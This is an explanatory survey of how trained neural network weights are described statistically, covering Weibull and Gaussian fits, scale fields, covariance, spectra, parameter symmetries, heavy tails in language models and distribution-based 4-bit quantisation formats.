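# Statistical descriptions of trained neural network weights: how they are made and what they show about training

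## What it means to describe trained weights statistically

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is noise. Training changes only the weights, but afterwards the network may recognise objects in photographs or continue a paragraph of text. To describe trained weights statistically, researchers fit a simple model to a whole population of them, for instance a probability distribution for all the weights in one layer, and then ask how much of the real network the model captures.

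Most of a network's weights are arranged in tables called weight matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by its weight matrix W and passes the result on, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Each row of W corresponds to one output and each column to one input. A neuron is one output together with the row of weights that produces it. The most familiar nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network with one hidden layer that uses ReLU computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x), ignoring constant offsets called biases.

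Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into training: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The learning rule starts from an initialisation, the random values that the weights have before training, which are typically independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. It then repeats one small step many thousands of times:

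θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 154 checkpoints per run for the Pythia language models, small open models that researchers use to study training: one at step 0, ten from step 1 to step 512, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000.

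### A training run as a random draw

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Running the same program on the same data with a different seed changes nearly every weight. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the weights from one run as a single draw from the probability distribution over all the sets of weights that the same recipe could have produced. In talk slides on the same work, *What has my network learned?*, Guth, Ménard and Rochette ask, "What is random and what is stable across different training runs?"

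Some direct evidence comes from language models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for ten runs per size. Final accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss jumped suddenly during training. The seeds agreed less on individual answers. Agreement between two seeds of the same model on multiple-choice questions settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that differently seeded models give to the next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities first became more similar and then diverged sharply. Only the larger models converged again, slowly and late in training. The training recipe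 therefore fixes some properties of a network quite closely and leaves others to chance, and a property seen in one run could be of either kind.

Ten draws is a small sample, and for most large models only one set of trained weights is public. Statistics on a single network is possible only because a layer contains hundreds or thousands of neurons. If each neuron's row of weights behaves like an independent draw from a distribution for its layer, one network contains a large sample from that distribution. This picture has a firm mathematical basis for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, but it is an assumption for deep networks because each layer has to fit the one before it. Guth and colleagues try to extend the picture to deep networks with their rainbow model.

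### Four levels of description

The crudest description of a weight matrix is its entry distribution, a histogram of all its numbers that ignores where each one sits. Bellido and Fiesler (1993) asked about this distribution in *Do Backpropagation trained neural networks have normal weight distributions?* (backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient). Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, summarizes it with two fitted numbers, a typical size and a shape k, which describes how spread out the sizes are and is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights. For a matrix of 512 rows and 512 columns, these two numbers replace 262,144. Shuffling all the entries at random would ruin the network without changing either number.

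A second kind of description records the typical weight size in each row and column. Each row or column corresponds to one channel, an output or input coordinate of the layer. Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, squares the weights in a row, averages the squares and takes the square root. The logarithm of that number, minus the median over all rows, is the row's entry in the scale field, and the same calculation gives the column entries. The 512-by-512 matrix yields 1,024 numbers. Unlike the histogram, scale fields show whether a wide spread of weight sizes arises because every row mixes large and small weights or because some rows have large weights throughout and others small weights throughout. They omit the signs and the pattern of weights inside each row.

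Covariance records which weights go together. Write wᵢ for the row of incoming weights of neuron i, and suppose the layer has n neurons whose weights average to roughly zero. The weight covariance is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

The number in row j and column k of C is the average, over all neurons, of the weight on input j times the weight on input k. If it is large and positive, neurons with a positive weight on one of these inputs tend to have a positive weight on the other. C preserves the combinations of inputs to which the layer responds most strongly, but it does not record which neuron has which weights, or any pattern that involves more than two weights at a time.

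The last level is the spectrum. Every matrix factorises as

W = U S Vᵀ

where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and S is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Multiplying by W therefore amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values of W, and their squares make up the spectrum. Our example matrix has 512 of them. Because WᵀW equals nC, the spectrum contains the same stretching that the covariance describes, with all information about direction thrown away.

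The covariance determines the spectrum and the column scales but not the row scales or the histogram of entries, so these levels do not follow a single order from coarse to fine. Three small matrices show how weights can match at one level and differ at another.

| | [[1,0],[0,1]] | [[1,1],[0,0]] | [[0,−1],[1,0]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the entries | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Typical size per row | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
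| Typical size per column | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Covariance C | [[½,0],[0,½]] | [[½,½],[½,½]] | [[½,0],[0,½]] |
| Singular values | 1, 1 | √2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Output for input (x, y) | (x, y) | (x + y, 0) | (−y, x) |

The first two matrices contain the same four numbers. The first leaves both inputs unchanged, while the second adds them together, so their difference can't be recovered. The second matrix's singular value of 0 shows this loss, but neither a histogram of the entries nor the column scales do.

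The third matrix rotates its input by 90 degrees. It matches the first matrix in every row of the table except the last, but it computes a different function. A researcher could measure all four levels perfectly and still not know which of the two matrices a network contains.

### Changes that leave the function alone

Conversely, two sets of weights can look different but compute exactly the same function. In the network W₂ ReLU(W₁x), swapping two rows of W₁ and the two matching columns of W₂ exchanges two hidden neurons and leaves the output unchanged. A hidden layer of 512 neurons has 512! such orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits.

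ReLU networks allow a second kind of change, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels this. Whole layers can be rescaled the same way, with one scaled up and the next scaled down.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and positive rescaling, alone or combined, are the only quasianalytic maps that act on all possible weight settings at once and never change the network's function. Quasianalyticity is a strong form of smoothness under which a map's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or Leaky ReLU. Particular weight settings can still give the same function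 for other reasons. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b). With a = 0, it outputs zero for every input whether b is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

Other architectures have other symmetries. In networks that use tanh as the nonlinear step, the only rescaling that leaves the output unchanged is a flip of sign. Transformers, which current language models use, have more freedom in their attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix with nothing nonlinear in between. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix applied to one side can therefore be cancelled by its inverse on the other. Many language models also rotate queries and keys according to each token's position, which removes most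 of this freedom. Ding calculates that one scale and one angle remain for each pair of coordinates.

Reordering the hidden neurons leaves the entry distribution and the singular values unchanged, but it reorders the row scales of W₁ and the rows and columns of the covariance of W₂. Comparing the second layers of two training runs therefore requires first matching their hidden coordinates, which the rainbow model does with a rotation. If rescaling multiplies a whole layer by a factor c, the shape k and the centred scale fields do not change, while the covariance and the spectrum grow by c². If c differs from neuron to neuron, all four levels of description can change even though the function stays the same.

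A weight statistic that can change while the network's function stays the same cannot be a property of the function alone, and several proposed measures of model quality fail for this reason. Such a statistic may still carry information about training. Deng and colleagues recall from earlier work that, in the idealised limit of infinitely small steps, training conserves the difference between the squared size of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights, so this difference preserves information about the initialisation. Real training, with finite steps on small batches of data, preserves the difference only approximately, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the two squared sizes towards equality. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have weights that reflect different training histories. A paper that reports a weight statistic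 should say whether it is meant to track the function or the training history, and the easiest way to start is to state how rescaling affects it.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

The statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes descriptive modelling, which represents the structure of data compactly, from predictive modelling, which forecasts new observations, and explanatory modelling, which tests claims about causes.

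Ding presents the Weibull fit as a description of a matrix's state and does not claim that either of the fit's two numbers predicts how well a model performs.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final test scores from simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and the variance of their singular values. They computed these statistics at every checkpoint and used them to sort the checkpoints into five states. They then counted how often each run visited each state and regressed the final scores on the counts. The regression accounted for 99 percent of the variance between seeds for the 410-million-weight models but only 3 percent for the 160-million-weight models. The difference arose because the larger size included the two runs that went wrong, which created a big gap in scores. The forecast also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so any warning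 would come late in training.

To explain trained weights, a researcher has to intervene on them. In the work on scale fields, Ding edited a trained model of about 70 million weights and measured the loss after each edit. In attention, the query and key matrices share channels, so each channel has a combined strength across the pair. One edit moved scale from one matrix to the other while preserving each channel's combined strength, and the loss changed only by rounding error, as the symmetry requires. Another edit evened out the combined strengths across channels while keeping the overall size of each matrix fixed, and the loss rose by 0.14 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). This is causal evidence that differences in channel strength matter to what this network computes, but it comes from one checkpoint of one run and doesn't show why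 training produced those differences.

Success in one of these uses does not carry over to the others. Shmueli explains this formally by splitting the expected error of a prediction into irreducible noise, the squared bias of the model, and the variance from estimating it on limited data. Reducing bias matters most for explanation, because the model should match the real mechanism. Prediction depends only on the total error, so a model with the wrong form but little variance can predict better than the true one. A weight statistic could therefore forecast test scores very well without helping to cause them.

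### The case for coarse statistics

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious case for expecting bulk statistics of weights to follow laws, under the name "learning mechanics". They start from the fact that training is fully observable: the update equation is known exactly, and a researcher can record every weight at every step. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, and they regard following the individual weights of a practical system as all but hopeless. Physicists faced the same obstacle with gases and found a law, PV = nRT, that relates pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules.

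The analogy alone would prove little, but the argument also rests on regularities in real networks. The loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, computation and network size. Sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights, also follows a pattern. When each step uses the full dataset, it typically climbs during training and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A bowl-shaped loss ½λθ² with curvature λ partly explains this. One step turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ, so once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Why real networks drift up to this boundary is only partly understood.

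In one of Simon and colleagues' examples, the first-layer matrix W₁ᵀW₁ of a trained network, which is the covariance C up to a constant, is roughly proportional to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the data. Here ∇f measures how the network's output f responds to small changes in each input. The first layer's covariance therefore tends to line up with the inputs to which the trained network is sensitive. They call the rule heuristic and inexact, and theory only partly explains it. Results like this would still make weight statistics useful, because they connect a bulk property of the weights to what the network does.

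The programme is still more a plan for future work than a finished theory. No one can yet derive the power-law exponents in realistic settings, and the clearest practical result so far is a set of rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. Simon and colleagues also warn that most bulk quantities follow no simple law, or at least do not seem to until plotted against the right variable. They do not expect learning mechanics to reveal what a particular network has learned about, say, grammar or chess. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, and they compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

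## Fitting a distribution to the individual weights of a matrix

Fitting a distribution to the entries of a weight matrix means finding a short formula for the histogram of a few million numbers. Some researchers find that trained weights are Gaussian, while others find heavy tails, meaning that very large values occur more often than in a Gaussian of the same width. Much of this disagreement comes from how they did the fitting.

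### From a matrix to a fitted curve

The first step is to fit each matrix separately. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each containing attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two or three feed-forward matrices, which process every token on its own. These matrices often start training at different scales. In Pythia-70m, the matrices on the input side of a block start with a standard deviation 1.9 times that of the matrices on the output side. When Ding fitted Pythia's matrices one at a time at step 0, each had a shape parameter k within about 0.001 of 1.205, the Gaussian value. Ding also pooled three kinds of matrix from Pythia-70m after one training step, and that fit gave a k of 1.153. The drop came from mixing Gaussians of different widths, but someone who saw only the pooled figure could easily mistake it for an effect of training.

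Next, the researcher chooses candidate families. Six appear in the literature on trained weights. Three describe the signed weights w, and three describe only their absolute values x.

| Family | Describes | Density, up to a constant factor | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | signed weights | exp(−w²/2σ²) | σ |
| Laplace | signed weights | exp(−abs(w)/b) | b |
| Student-t | signed weights | (1 + w²/νs²)^(−(ν+1)/2) | ν, s |
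| Weibull | sizes | x^(k−1) exp(−(x/λ)^k) | k, λ |
| Gamma | sizes | x^(a−1) exp(−x/s) | a, s |
| Lognormal | sizes | (1/x) exp(−(ln x − m)²/2s²) | m, s |

The formulas for signed weights assume a mean of zero, which is approximately correct. In the two models that Ding checked, the mean of a matrix never reached 1 percent of its standard deviation. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The tails of a Student-t distribution depend on its degrees of freedom, ν. They are very heavy when ν is 1 or 2, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows.

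Fitting a distribution means choosing its parameters, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed weights most probable. A common check of the fit is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest difference, at any value, between the fraction of weights below that value and the fraction that the fitted distribution predicts. A KS distance of 0.01 means that the two fractions never differ by more than one percentage point.

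Formal tests of fit are of little use here because almost any trained matrix would fail them. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, and a standard KS test on that many independent numbers would reject a Gaussian at a distance of about 0.0003. It is more useful to measure how large the misfit is and to check whether it lies among the typical weights or the extreme ones.

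The last step is to repeat the same fit on the weights at initialisation. If nobody has released a step-0 checkpoint, the fit can be calculated from the initialisation recipe, which is usually public.

### The Weibull protocol

Ding's protocol drops the sign of every weight, sorts the sizes, and discards the smallest tenth and the largest tenth. Under a Weibull distribution, the fraction F of sizes below x is 1 − exp(−(x/λ)^k). Rearranging and taking logarithms twice gives

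ln(−ln(1 − F)) = k ln x − k ln λ

If the weights follow a Weibull distribution, a plot of the left-hand side against ln x, called a probability plot, is therefore a straight line. The protocol fits this line by least squares. The slope gives the shape k, and the intercept then gives the scale λ.

Gaussian weights do not lie exactly on such a line, because their absolute values follow a half-normal distribution (the right half of a bell curve), which is not a Weibull distribution.

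| Percentile of the sizes | Size x, in units of σ | ln x | ln(−ln(1 − F)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.126 | −2.07 | −2.25 |
| 50th | 0.674 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 90th | 1.645 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The slope is 1.12 between the first two points and 1.35 between the last two, so the plot bends slightly upwards. The least-squares line through the whole middle 80 percent has a slope of 1.2054, which gives the reference value of about 1.20. Changing σ shifts every ln x by the same amount and does not change the slope, so the reference value holds for Gaussian weights with any σ. The fitted λ is 0.8875σ.

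The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th is 13 at k = 1.2, 22 at k = 1, and 47 at k = 0.8. A lower k means that small and large weights lie further apart, even when the extremes are left out.

Ding justifies the trim on the grounds that sampling noise makes the plot's vertical coordinate very noisy near both ends. The variance of this noise is smallest near the 80th percentile and already about 6.5 times larger at the 10th. In a matrix with millions of weights, however, even the noisier values are quite precise. Ding compared trims on the feed-forward matrices of 12 open models, and the results suggest that the choice matters little as long as the reference value is computed with the same trim.

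| Share of weights in the fit | k for exactly Gaussian weights | Median k, trained feed-forward matrices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.151 | 1.143 | −0.008 |
| 90% | 1.191 | 1.182 | −0.009 |
| 80% | 1.205 | 1.195 | −0.010 |

Comparing an untrimmed fit with the trimmed reference would show k falling by 0.06, nearly all of it because the window changed, so a value of k means little unless the paper also states the trim.

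### What the trim leaves out

Because of the trim, k describes the body of the distribution and gives almost no information about the most extreme weights. During the training of Pythia-70m, one weight grew to 1.2, while the fitted k of the pooled matrices moved only from 1.153 to 1.167. That weight was 14.3 times the 99th percentile of the sizes. In a Gaussian sample with as many values, the largest would be about twice the 99th percentile.

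Ding found such outliers in all eight models where they could be measured. In the typical block, the largest weight was between 7 and 28 times the 99th percentile, depending on the model. In one block of OLMo-1-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, the ratio was 107. k and λ alone don't describe these outliers, so the extremes need a separate measurement, such as the ratio of the largest weight to the 99th percentile.

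Leaving them out does, however, make k vary much less between matrices than kurtosis, the traditional measure of heavy tails. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights divided by the square of their average second power, and it is 3 for a Gaussian. The fourth powers make it depend heavily on a few extreme weights. Across 475 trained feed-forward matrices, the standard deviation of k was 0.6 percent of its mean, while that of kurtosis (measured as the excess over 3) was 231 percent of its mean. Kurtosis is therefore a poor way to tell whether the bulk of a matrix has changed.

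### Why a Weibull distribution

To choose a family, Ding fitted Weibull, gamma and lognormal distributions by maximum likelihood to the middle 80 percent of weight sizes in each of 1,220 matrices from six models. Ding then compared how probable each fit made the weights in that range and how well it predicted the 99th percentile, which lay outside the range. The Weibull fitted best within the range for every trained feed-forward matrix except nine that Ding had set aside as abnormal, but its lead over the gamma was tiny. The families differed more at the 99th percentile. For feed-forward matrices, the typical error there was about 26 percent for the Weibull and 45 percent for the gamma, while the lognormal was wrong by a factor of nearly six.

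The result is weaker evidence for a Weibull law than it looks. The Weibull also fit best on all 128 matrices taken at the start of training, where the weights are Gaussian by construction, even though its typical error at the 99th percentile there was about 30 percent. The correct distribution for the magnitudes of those weights is the half-normal, which wasn't among the three candidates. Ding also didn't fit the half-normal or the Student-t to the trained matrices. The comparison shows that the Weibull approximates a nearly half-normal distribution better than the other two candidates do.

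Fitting a more flexible family, the generalised gamma, does recover the starting distribution. Its density is proportional to x^(ac−1) exp(−(x/s)^c), and it becomes the Weibull when a = 1, the ordinary gamma when c = 1 and the half-normal when a = 0.5 and c = 2. Fits to the initial matrices gave medians of a = 0.502 and c = 1.997. Ding argues that the Weibull works well after training because it leaves c free, and c controls how quickly large weights become rare. This is plausible, but Ding fitted the generalised gamma only to the initial matrices, so nobody has yet measured how a and c change during training. For now, the Weibull is best used to measure how far the weights have moved from initialisation, where its fitted values are known.

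### Are trained weights Gaussian?

For most matrices in a large language model, the body of the distribution is very close to Gaussian. The clearest measurement is in *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a theory of weight compression that assumes Gaussian weights applies to real models. It fitted a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution to every matrix in the 32 blocks of Llama-2-7B. The feed-forward, value and output matrices all had KS distances to the Gaussian below 1 percent, and for each type the Gaussian fit better than the Laplace in at least 30 blocks. Query and key matrices had somewhat heavier tails, and the Laplace fit the key matrices better in about half of the blocks. Two newer Llama models showed the same pattern.

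Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, conclude that the weights of large models "truly follow a Gaussian distribution". They examined nine language, vision and multimodal models. For each matrix, they discarded weights more than three standard deviations from the mean and computed the kurtosis of the rest. They compared each model's average kurtosis, which ranged from 2.83 to 3.33, with the Gaussian value of 3.

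That comparison uses the wrong reference. A complete Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, but one cut off at three standard deviations has a kurtosis of 2.83 and keeps 99.73 percent of its values. Eight of the nine models kept only 99.18 to 99.51 percent and had a kurtosis of at least 3.02, so Si and colleagues' results show mildly heavy tails in those eight. Only the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT matched a Gaussian. It matched to two decimals with no variation between matrices, as freshly initialised weights also would. The results still support their conclusion that departures from a Gaussian are small in most large models. They studied finished models and the changes that fine-tuning makes to them, so their data can't show whether weights stay Gaussian at every stage of pretraining.

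Si and colleagues also infer that the individual weights behave like independent noise. A histogram cannot support this inference, because it does not record each weight's position in the matrix. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a language model by adding a fixed random Gaussian matrix to each weight matrix and training only 72 numbers that set the sizes of these additions. The average score on eight language tasks was 71.7 when only the final output layer was trained, 78.6 with the random additions, and 88.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. So random additions of a well-chosen size can help, but the remaining gap of almost ten points suggests that the specific values of learned weights matter a good deal.

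Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained a three-layer fully connected network with 100 hidden units per layer to recognise handwritten digits. Its weights had clearly heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution described the tails reasonably well. A small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image, gave the same result. In a 20-layer image network, the ν of the fitted Student-t distribution was small in the early layers, which indicates heavy tails, and much larger in the later layers, which were approximately Gaussian. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the early layers have heavy tails because their filters respond to small patches of an image, which requires a few large weights inside the patch and many near zero outside it.

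The aim was to find out what to assume about weights before seeing any data, a choice that Bayesian methods require. Replacing the usual Gaussian assumption with a heavy-tailed one generally improved test accuracy in the fully connected Bayesian networks tested.

Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, fitted Gaussian and Student-t distributions to about 30 networks and concluded that the Student-t usually fits better, typically with ν in single digits. They consider a Gaussian good enough when ν is above roughly 10. The average ν across layers was 6.8 for Llama-2-7B, 2.7 for the image network ResNet18, and 13.1 for the older language model BERT.

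Their comparison is somewhat tilted toward the Student-t, which has an extra parameter to fit and contains the Gaussian as a limiting case. Even so, the Student-t's advantage was often small. In the 125-million-weight language model OPT-125M, its KS distance was only 0.004 lower on average. Their table also lists the same values for BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B in every column, which looks like a copying error.

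### What reconciles the results

The studies differ partly because they measure different regions of the histogram. Suppose that one weight in a thousand in a Gaussian matrix moves out to 20 standard deviations. The fraction of weights below any given value changes by at most 0.001, so the KS distance from the original curve stays very small, but the kurtosis jumps from 3 to about 83. A matrix can therefore have both a Gaussian body and a heavy tail, and Ding's feed-forward matrices fit that description.

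How far the weights depart from a Gaussian also depends on the type of matrix, and an average over the whole model hides this. Ding finds the largest departures in query and key matrices, as do Lifar and colleagues, though the size of the departure varies between model families. But in OPT-125M, Dotzel and colleagues found the heaviest tails in the second feed-forward matrix (ν = 5.7), while the query and key matrices were close to the cut-off they used for a Gaussian.

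Network size is a weaker explanation for heavy tails. The small networks of Fortuin and colleagues have heavier tails than most large transformers, but they also differ in architecture, data and training method. Larger networks are also not always more Gaussian. Within one family of image networks in the data of Dotzel and colleagues, ν falls from 2.7 in ResNet18 to 2.0 in the much deeper ResNet101.

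A matrix's weights can also have a heavy tail when each row or column is Gaussian but the rows or columns have different widths, just as pooling produced a heavy tail for Pythia-70m. The Student-t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, so a good Student-t fit cannot rule this out.

These explanations do not settle every conflict. For Mistral-7B, an open language model, Dotzel and colleagues report an average ν of 1.7 and show a feed-forward matrix that the Gaussian fits poorly even near the peak. For a Student-t with ν = 2, the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the absolute values is about 21, which corresponds to a k of roughly 1.0. Ding's median k for the same model's feed-forward matrices is between 1.186 and 1.204. Both results describe the body of the distribution, so outliers cannot explain the gap. The results for Llama-2-7B also conflict, though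 less severely. The Student-t's average advantage there was 0.025 in KS distance, so the Gaussian's distance must have averaged at least that much, yet it was below 0.01 for five of the seven matrix types in Lifar and colleagues' data. The fitting methods probably differ in some way that matters, and running both on the same files would be an easy way to check.

### A bad fit that led somewhere

Ding always checks first whether the Weibull line fits, then reads k, and only then λ. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows why. Nearly all feed-forward matrices in the survey gave almost straight probability plots, with an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of about 0.998. In the nine feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-7B's first three blocks, however, R² fell as low as 0.973 and k as low as 0.57. The Weibull fit typically missed the 99th percentile of these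 matrices by a factor of about 80, and the gamma and lognormal families failed on them as well.

The reason was visible in the histograms on a logarithmic scale, where the weights formed a main group with sizes around 0.01 and a second group around 0.001. In four of the nine matrices the two groups made separate peaks, and in the other five the small weights formed a shoulder. No curve from any of the three families could describe both groups, and the fitted k and λ did not describe either one.

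Ding went back to the raw matrices to find where the small weights were. Each feed-forward layer in Qwen has three matrices, called "gate", "up" and "down". The gate and up matrices each turn the block's input into 18,944 intermediate values. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the gate values, multiplies the results by the up values entry by entry, and uses the down matrix to return to the original width. Intermediate channel i therefore corresponds to row i of the gate and up matrices and column i of the down matrix.

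In the second block, Ding placed a threshold in the valley between the two groups and looked for channels with at least 90 percent of their weights below it. This picked out 5,341 rows of the gate matrix, 6,636 rows of the up matrix and 5,402 columns of the down matrix. The three lists had 5,031 channels in common, or 27 percent of the layer's channels, compared with about 530 expected if the lists were unrelated. These shared channels held between 52 and 61 percent of the weights below the threshold, so most of the second group came from channels that training had left with tiny weights throughout. The stored values included thousands of distinct numbers, so rounding had not created the group.

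Ding examined seven Qwen models with three billion or more weights, and all of them had the same low k in early blocks. Four Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights and nine models of other families did not have it. The cause is unknown, since the larger Qwen models also differ from the smaller ones in depth and training.

The consequences for the model are uncertain too. Because the layer multiplies gate and up values together, a channel whose weights are ten times smaller in all three matrices should contribute roughly a thousandth as much for the same input. These channels may do almost nothing, but Ding did not remove them to check. A weight's size is also an unreliable guide to its importance. Lifar and colleagues found a few gate and up rows with unusually large weights in Qwen3-8B. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than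 0.01.

### Number formats built on a fitted distribution

The shape of the distribution of a matrix's weights is useful for compression. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation replaces it with a shorter code. A 4-bit code can represent only 16 different values, and the best choice of values depends on how the weights are distributed.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat), a format designed for weights that follow a Gaussian distribution. It splits a matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that all the values lie between −1 and 1. It then replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels, one of which is exactly zero. The levels come from the quantiles of a Gaussian and are spaced so that each level should be used about equally often. They are close together near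 zero, where most weights are, and further apart towards the ends.

NF4 was part of a method for fine-tuning large models on modest hardware. The method stores the original weights in 4 bits and trains only a small set of added weights. Dettmers and colleagues report that it cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. NF4 also gave better results than standard 4-bit integers and floating-point numbers, so the Gaussian assumption was at least accurate enough to be useful.

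Dotzel and colleagues built SF4 (Student Float) the same way as NF4, but used the quantiles of a Student-t distribution with ν = 5 instead of a Gaussian. The lowest level is −1 in both formats. The next is about −0.70 in NF4 and about −0.63 in SF4, so SF4 has a wider gap at the edge and its other levels are packed more tightly around zero.

The correction usually helped, but often only slightly. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Llama-2-7B scored 73.9 percent at full precision, 71.2 with NF4 and 72.0 with SF4. Phi-2, another language model, did slightly worse with SF4 than with NF4 on the same test. The gain was larger for ResNet18, whose weights have much heavier tails. Its accuracy was 69.8 percent at full precision, 58.0 with NF4 and 63.1 with SF4, although this test also compressed the values passing between layers.

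The assumed distribution matters less when weights are scaled in small blocks, because an outlier then distorts the scale only for the other weights in its block. When Dotzel and colleagues used a single scale for each channel of Phi-2, average accuracy fell by 4.9 percent with NF4 and 3.7 percent with SF4. With blocks of 32 weights, it fell by about 1 percent with both, and NF4 was slightly better.

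The scaling also changes the distribution that the levels have to match. Dividing by the largest absolute value puts one weight in every block at exactly −1 or 1, but almost never puts weights at both. NF4 reserves a level for each end, so one of them is nearly unused in each block. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) proposes keeping the sign of the weight with the largest absolute value when dividing by it. That weight then always becomes 1, so the level at −1 can be moved, which lowers the overall rounding error.

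Instead of choosing 16 levels, Lifar and colleagues round weights to an evenly spaced grid and then compress the resulting integers with a general-purpose algorithm, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. An outlier takes a few extra bits but does not change the grid for other weights. They still use the Gaussian assumption to prove that, at fine resolution, the method needs at most about a quarter of a bit per weight more than the theoretical minimum.

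## Separating differences in scale between channels

A histogram of a whole weight matrix can have heavy tails even when none of its rows does. Suppose each row contains zero-mean Gaussian weights, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the rows and 1.5 in the other half. Each row has a kurtosis of 3, the Gaussian value. Across the whole matrix, the average square of the weights is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. The average fourth power of a zero-mean Gaussian is three times the square of its variance, so the average across the matrix is 3 × (0.0625 + 5.0625)/2 = 7.69. The kurtosis of the whole matrix is therefore 7.69/1.25², or about 4.9.

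The wide rows contain nearly all the largest weights, while the weights in the narrow rows cluster near zero. Ding's Weibull protocol would give a k of about 1.04 for the pooled matrix and 1.205 for either group alone. To explain such a matrix, a researcher would need to find out why some rows have three times the scale of others, not why a few weights are very large.

Pooling Gaussian rows can only raise the kurtosis, but small differences in scale raise it very little. If the rows' standard deviations follow a lognormal distribution and typically differ by 10 percent, the pooled kurtosis is 3.12. Si and colleagues report average kurtosis values mostly just above 3 for large models, so their nearly Gaussian histograms are compatible with differences of this size or somewhat larger.

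In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and colleagues ran a normality test on each hidden unit of a LLaMA model separately and found that different units had different normal distributions. About 7.5 percent of the units failed the test, against the 5 percent expected by chance, and they warn that the test may be inaccurate for samples this large. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* (2022) presents a similar mathematical model, in which each node has its own random variance that sets the spread of the Gaussian weights on its outgoing connections. The model is an assumption made to study very wide networks, so measurements are needed to tell whether trained matrices fit it.

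### Balancing the rows and columns

Ding separates the scales of the channels from the rest of the matrix by writing

W = s·D_r·Z·D_c

Here s is the root mean square (RMS) of all the weights, the square root of their average square. Z, the balanced core, has the same signs as W, but each of its rows and columns has an RMS of 1. D_r multiplies each row of Z by its own positive number, and D_c does the same for each column.

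The algorithm divides each row by its RMS, then each column by its RMS. Rescaling the columns changes the rows again, so it repeats the two steps until the row and column RMS values all settle at 1. The method goes back to work by Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp in 1967.

| Stage | Matrix | RMS of rows | RMS of columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [[8, −1], [2, 1]] | 5.70, 1.58 | 5.83, 1.00 |
| Rows divided once | [[1.40, −0.18], [1.26, 0.63]] | 1, 1 | 1.34, 0.46 |
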